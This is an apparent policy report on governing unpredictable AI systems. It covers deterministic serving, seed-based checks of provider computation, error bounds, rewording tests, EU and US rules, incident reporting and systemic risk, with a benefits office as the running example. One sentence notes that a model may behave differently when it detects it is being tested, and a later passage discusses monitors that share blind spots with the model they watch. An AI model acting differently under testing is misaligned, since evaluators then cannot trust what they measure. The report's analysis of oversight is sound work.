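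| Outside checks of the computation | Measures | Measures | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Repeated trials with error bounds | Measures | Measures | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Tests with rewordings | No effect | No effect | Measures | No effect | No effect |
| Limits on where a system may operate | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes | No effect |
| Monitoring in use | No effect | No effect | No effect | Measures | Measures |
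| Pre-agreed change plans | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Compute thresholds that trigger tests | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Measures |
| Tests during training | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Measures |
| Forecasts of new abilities | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes, if right |
| Staged release | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
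| Human review | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Incident reporting | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Liability | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

### Rounding and random draws

Turning off the random draw removes sampling variation, if the supplier still offers that setting. Rounding differences remain, and some of the variation may reappear as different answers to differently worded prompts.

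Deterministic serving removes the rounding differences by keeping the order of addition fixed. By itself, it has no effect on sampling variation, because the random draw can still be used with it. It can also be expensive. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, batch-invariant software produced up to 74 per cent less text per second than the standard version. At that rate, a provider would need almost four times as many machines for the same work.

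Keeping records takes far fewer resources. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union recommend that testers keep all inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider and settings (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The provider matters because companies can run the same model with different limits on prompt length or compress its weights to different degrees. If the office also records the seed and the software version, an engineer can rerun an answer and change one condition at a time. But records of past answers can't show how the assistant would have handled a wording or a case that nobody sent it.

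### Checking a provider's computation from outside

A record shows which model a provider says it ran. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check that claim. Providers have a reason to run a lower-precision version, since storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 takes about a quarter of the memory. They can also make mistakes. Anthropic took weeks to discover a fault that stopped its models from choosing the most likely tokens, and some users got Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts.

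The simplest check would be to run the model again and compare the texts, but rounding makes even honest runs differ. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how large each disagreement is. Most serving software makes the random draw by adding a random number, generated from the seed, to each token's score and picking the highest total. This gives each token the same chance of being picked as the method described earlier. At a temperature of 1, one draw might look like this:

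```
                        "qualify"    "may"    "cannot"
score                     2.00       1.00       0.00
number from the seed      0.10       1.09       0.20
total                     2.10       2.09       0.20
```

A checker with the same model and seed gets the same table, apart from rounding, and expects "qualify". If the provider's text has "may" instead, its total is only 0.01 away from the total for "qualify", which rounding could easily explain, but for "cannot" the gap is 1.90, which rounding almost certainly can't explain. The checker caps the largest gaps, averages them all over many tokens, and compares the average with the usual range for honest runs.

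At each step, the checker starts from the provider's text up to that point, so one early difference doesn't invalidate all the later comparisons. It can also process the whole text at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each setup. When the provider was honest, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The check distinguished 4-bit compression from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect milder compression of the model's working memory. A change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect. On the largest model, the standard version of the check detected it reliably when the provider and checker used the same hardware and software, but not when the honest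 runs came from different types of GPU.

A simpler check measures only the average probability of the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider could pass it by compressing the model and then adjusting the temperature until the average looked right. The seed-based check still detected this. The researchers also tried a version in which the provider sends a short numerical fingerprint of the model's internal activity. It detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, but it doesn't verify the random draw, because a provider could write any text and then compute a matching fingerprint.

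Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees, but they are far too slow. For a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, one method would need about 23 days for one stage and 18 days for another.

The seed-based check needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can use it on an open model, and at a temperature of zero they don't need the seed. For a closed model, the developer would have to give an auditor access. Someone also has to decide which differences are harmless. One widely used software package differed from the others about as much as the milder compression did, although it was running the same model at full precision.

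This is a good way for a regulator to tell rounding differences from a provider's failure to run the model it promised. But a provider that does run the promised model will pass even if that model gives carers bad advice.

### Repeated trials and error bounds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance in February 2026 on how to state the uncertainty in test scores. NIST's summary of the guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The office usually wants the second figure, because next year's applicants will send different questions from those in the test.

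How much repeated runs improve that estimate depends on the variance split introduced earlier, applied here to test cases instead of wordings:

```
variance of the score = (variance between cases
                         + variance within a case / runs per case)
                        / number of cases
```

Take the two assistants that were both right 90 per cent of the time. Assistant A has a 90 per cent chance on every case, while assistant B is always right on nine cases in ten and always wrong on the tenth. With 250 test cases, the 95 per cent margins of error are:

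| | One run per case | Four runs per case |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | ±3.7 points | ±1.9 points |
| Assistant B | ±3.7 points | ±3.7 points |

Rerunning the test halves the uncertainty about A but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about B. A single run already gives B's exact accuracy on those 250 cases, so the office needs new cases to learn more about B.

NIST found a similar contrast in real results. Some of the 22 models it studied averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Their answers to a given question varied more from run to run on the logic set, a difference that a buyer who saw only the averages would have missed.

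The guidance is voluntary, and so is a draft on how to run such tests, which the agency opened for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names technical staff as the main audience but also mentions people who buy AI systems. Princeton University researchers objected in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because one run isn't enough to distinguish assistants like A and B.

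Their request seems reasonable for a system that makes decisions about people. Repeated runs at a temperature of zero on a busy server also reveal rounding differences. But error bounds, including the rule of three, apply only to cases like those in the test.

### Tests with rewordings

A regulator could require suppliers to test several wordings of each case, but current guidance is vague about this. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, mentions varying "the strength of prompts" as one way to show that a test is sound. A developer could do that without testing how an ordinary applicant might phrase the same question. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to recommend that test reports show how results change with rewording.

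A workable requirement for the benefits office might be a test of 300 cases, with ten wordings of each case and five runs per wording, for a total of 15,000 answers. The supplier would report the average accuracy and how often the majority verdict changed between wordings of the same case.

The computing would probably cost less than the staff time. Checking that each of the 3,000 wordings means the same as the original would take a caseworker 50 hours at one minute per wording. The office should also keep some wordings secret. Otherwise the supplier could adjust the assistant until it handled the published ones, and the test would be a poor guide to how it would handle the next applicant.

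This test measures prompt sensitivity but doesn't reduce it. If the results are bad, the office can replace the free-text box with a form.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A limit on where a system may operate keeps it out of some unfamiliar conditions altogether. In November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Such a limit doesn't change the other kinds of unpredictability within the permitted area, and it prevents any good the system would have done outside that area. If the office sends all self-employed applicants to a caseworker, they may get better answers but wait longer for them.

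A limit also works only if someone can recognise when the system has reached it. Monitoring can help by showing that applicants have changed, or that people are using the assistant for something new. In a March 2026 report, NIST researchers described a growing need for monitoring in real-world settings, although they also consider tests before release valuable. Ordinary monitoring won't reveal much about the effects of sampling, rounding or wording, because each applicant normally sends one message and gets one answer. To see those effects, the office would have to send repeated and reworded messages.

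Staged release limits how many people a fault can affect before anyone notices it. Suppose an assistant wrongly cuts off one applicant in 2,000. If the office releases it to 200,000 people at once, it will harm about 100 of them. If the office starts with 10,000 people, it will harm about five, and there is a 99 per cent chance of at least one case that could alert the office. Staged release works whatever the cause of the fault, as long as the first group includes the kinds of people who will come later. For example, a trial in one city could easily miss the problems of seasonal farm workers.

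Pre-agreed change plans cover changes made to a product after its first review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, and significant changes can require another review. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, a company can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. In its 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

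For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could allow the company to release the retrained version only if it found at least 92 per cent of tumours in a fixed set of test images. If the retrained version could also diagnose heart disease, the company would need the FDA's permission to sell it for that purpose.

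Such a plan limits the harm from unfamiliar conditions by making repairs faster, and it limits the harm from new abilities by keeping unplanned uses out of the approved product. But it covers only changes the company thought of, and the company still needs monitoring to find out that hospitals have bought new scanners.

### New abilities

Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will take, but not which abilities it will produce. This makes computation a convenient trigger for extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token, so this model would be close to the threshold:

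```
6 × 100 billion weights × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10^25
```

The threshold determines which developers have to look for an ability, but doesn't measure any ability itself. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that it covered all the leading models in July 2025. But the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned the European Commission of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested raising it or adding criteria based on ability. A threshold can also miss abilities that a model gains from more computation while it is answering, or from a small amount of further training, as the half-billion-weight model with emergent misalignment did.

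Developers above the threshold can follow the Code of Practice or show another way that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that following the Code reduces their paperwork. The EU has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to run lighter tests during development, at points they choose in advance, and a full assessment before release. Suppose a company tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If a dangerous ability appears just after the third test, the company will not discover it until the fourth, after the run's total computation has nearly doubled. More frequent tests would find it sooner but take more staff and computing time.

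Tests can also miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, so Measure 3.2 requires some open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This may reveal such an ability, but it isn't guaranteed to. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to report any signs of this.

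Measure 1.1 also requires companies to forecast. Each company defines levels of risk mainly by what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through every step of making a weapon, and includes at least one level that the model hasn't reached. The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions.

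A correct forecast removes the surprise, although the ability remains. An incorrect one can give a false sense of how much time is left. Suppose a company expects to reach the next level when its models can handle tasks eight times as long as they do now, which is three doublings:

```
doubling every 7 months:     3 × 7   = 21 months
doubling every 3.6 months:   3 × 3.6 ≈ 11 months
```

A company that relied on METR's original trend would expect 21 months to prepare its safeguards, but at the pace METR reported in November 2026 it would have 11. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that accounts for such uncertainties, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, but it doesn't set the size of the margin. Measure 1.1 doesn't help with an ability that isn't on anyone's list of levels.

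### Tools that act whatever the cause

A caseworker who knows the benefit rules can correct a wrong answer without knowing whether it came from a random draw or an unusual case. This makes human review useful before anyone has found the cause, but it is expensive. If the office gets 200,000 applications a year and each check takes ten minutes, it needs about 20 full-time caseworkers. The office might save money by checking only the cases in which the assistant reports low confidence, but it would miss mistakes reported with high confidence. Reviewers also get tired and may start to approve whatever the assistant suggests.

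According to the Princeton researchers, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough to help a person who checks its work, but not to act alone.

Incident reporting limits harm by helping people prevent a repeat. The Paypers, a news site about payments, reported the two state deadlines in this table in November 2026:

| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days |
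| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

SB 53 also sets a 24-hour reporting deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state laws cover critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Neither law would require a supplier to report that its assistant had given the cleaner and her neighbour different answers. A benefits office that wants to hear about such cases has to put a reporting duty in the contract.

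The EU Code also requires an analysis of the cause, which may follow the first report and must include the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. Those may be enough to diagnose a problem with wording, but an investigator who suspects a random draw or a rounding difference will also want the seed and server details.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts assessed 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91 per cent of them agreed that incident reporting and sharing security information would be effective. This is evidence of broad support, but it does not measure how many incidents reporting prevents.

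Liability gives a company a reason to look for faults that no rule covers, and it can compensate people after a failure. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, an injured person doesn't have to show which kind of unpredictability caused a defect. But compensation can't undo a death, and a bankrupt company may not be able to pay.

### Three rules that miss their target

Suppose a procurement rule says that an assistant "must always give the same output for the same input". The supplier could turn off the random draw and pay for deterministic serving, or it could store each answer and resend it whenever the same message arrives. Either way it would comply, but the cleaner and her neighbour would still get different answers. Hardly any two applicants send exactly the same message, so the rule would barely affect the answers they get.

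The US government is starting to face such choices. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support AI testing during procurement. A better contract would cap the error rate and how often verdicts change across wordings. If the office also needs exact reruns for appeals, it can use the definition of determinism from Qin and colleagues, which requires the model's token scores to be identical to the last bit whenever the model, server setup, prompt and random-number generator state are the same. It would need this only for the reruns, not for every request.

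A one-off test before release fails in a different way. Return to the assistant that is right about 98 per cent of employees and 70 per cent of self-employed people. This time, suppose the share of self-employed applicants rises by three percentage points a month:

```
                    self-employed    right overall
at release                5%             96.6%
after 8 months           29%             89.9%
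after 24 months          77%             76.4%
```

If the office requires 90 per cent accuracy, a two-year certificate would be wrong for about 16 of its 24 months. A larger test before release wouldn't help. Testing 100,000 cases would measure the first figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point but would give the office no information about the last.

Tracking the share of self-employed applicants would take little effort and let the office spot a problem in time. Checking 200 recent answers a month would also reveal problems the office hadn't thought of. This would take 50 hours a month, at 15 minutes per answer, and the results would have a margin of error of about four points. The EU Code takes a similar approach for general-purpose models. Companies have to update their risk reports when a model's abilities or uses change materially, and usually every six months for their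 most capable models.

Now suppose that legislators hear about chatbots contradicting themselves and require consistency tests for every model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A small model could easily escape the rule:

```
6 × 7 billion weights × 2 trillion tokens ≈ 8.4 × 10^22
```

This is about 120 times below the threshold, yet an office could use such a model to advise every applicant in the country. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 would make its answers vary much more without any additional training compute. The threshold also wouldn't single out the less consistent models, since Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A rule about contradictory benefits advice should apply to all systems that give benefits advice, whatever their size.

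### Harms that nobody can foresee

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, rejects much of the risk-management approach for generative AI. She distinguishes managing risk, where people know the possible outcomes, from managing uncertainty, where they don't. In her view, generative systems tend towards "continuous adaptation and infinite variety", and people use them in complex, changing societies. She concludes that rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for specific uses, remedies for harm and, arguably, insurance, because she worries that heavier rules would discourage useful inventions.

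She is right that nobody can write a test for a harm that nobody has imagined, and none of the tools in the table changes that. But her description combines several kinds of unpredictability, most of which are at least partly measurable. An assistant can produce an endless variety of sentences and still give wrong advice at a steady rate, which an office can estimate from a sample. Most models also keep the same weights between releases, so they don't adapt continuously. An office that skipped these tests because some harms are unforeseeable would let through many harms it could have predicted.

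People can also limit a harm without foreseeing its cause. The office could let an agent stop no more than 20 payments a day without a caseworker's approval. If each payment is €100 and the office corrects mistakes within a week, one day's failure can delay at most €2,000 in weekly payments, whether the cause was a strange prompt or an ability that nobody expected. However, the cap also delays the agent when it is right to stop a payment, and it covers only the ways of stopping a payment that people thought of.

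Insurance would help people who had suffered a loss, but insurers need forecasts too. If the chance of a claim could be anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the fair price of a policy varies a hundredfold. Shared models make this harder. Suppose 100 offices each have a 1 per cent chance of a €1 million loss in a year. The expected total is €1 million in both of these cases:

| | What the insurer faces |
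|---|---|
| The offices fail independently | Less than a one in a million chance of losing €10 million or more |
| All use the same model and fail together | A 1 per cent chance of losing €100 million |

An insurer would probably ask for test results and limits on use before covering the second group, so in practice insurance would depend on many of the tools that Howell considers insufficient.

Her preference for rules about specific uses is easier to accept. The cleaner needs a quick appeal and back payment if the assistant was wrong, and the office can provide both without predicting the mistake. For an error that could kill thousands of people, compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for testing and staged release, even though these can't guarantee that the error won't happen.

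### Systems that surprise as a whole

The tools in the table mostly apply to one system at a time. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that this approach misses an important source of surprises. Complexity theory studies systems with many interacting parts, such as insect colonies and financial markets, in which a small change can have a large effect. One part's output can become another's input, and a failure in one network can spread to the next. For example, a power cut may bring down the internet connections that engineers need to restore the power.

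Something similar could happen with benefit claims. Applicants might use AI assistants to reword their forms until the office's assistant approves them. If the supplier later trains a new version on the approved forms, it may learn to treat this style as a sign of a valid claim, and more applicants would then copy it. The office could end up approving people for how they write, even if each assistant passes its own tests.

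Kolt and colleagues object that the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which largely leaves out surprises of this kind. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, keep adapting their rules, and sometimes act on incomplete evidence. For instance, a regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim test results instead of waiting for the final ones.

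Their reason is that the harm from waiting can multiply, while the harm from acting early often grows only steadily. If a fault has reached ten offices and the number doubles every week, a regulator who waits six weeks for a full study will face 640 affected offices. Pandemic lockdowns work better early for the same reason, even though officials know less then.

Kolt and colleagues' argument for early action is strong for failures that spread, but many failures don't. An assistant that applies an outdated savings limit will mislead roughly the same number of people each week, so waiting another week for better evidence adds only another week of the same harm. Kolt and colleagues accept that the degree of connection between systems matters, and that systems in closed environments probably pose less severe risks. A regulator should therefore find out whether a failure can pass from one system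 to another before using their argument.

Existing tools can address some of this unpredictability. The EU Code lists interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk, and developers can simulate some of these interactions before release. Monitoring and incident reports can reveal patterns that no single company would see, if someone compares reports across companies. Offices can also reduce the number of connections, for example by not training on forms that their own assistant approved. But nobody can test a new model with every other system it will interact with, partly because some of those systems don't exist yet.

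Kolt and colleagues doubt that people can check AI systems by hand at the scale required, and suggest that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. But if the oversight system uses the same model as the assistants it monitors, it may miss the same unusual cases. A different model would help, but it would cost more and might still share some training data.

Early action on weak evidence will also produce false alarms. These are more acceptable when the regulator can easily reverse its decision. Sending a hundred benefits offices back to human caseworkers for a week would cause delays, but suddenly withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on could start the kind of chain reaction the regulator was trying to prevent.
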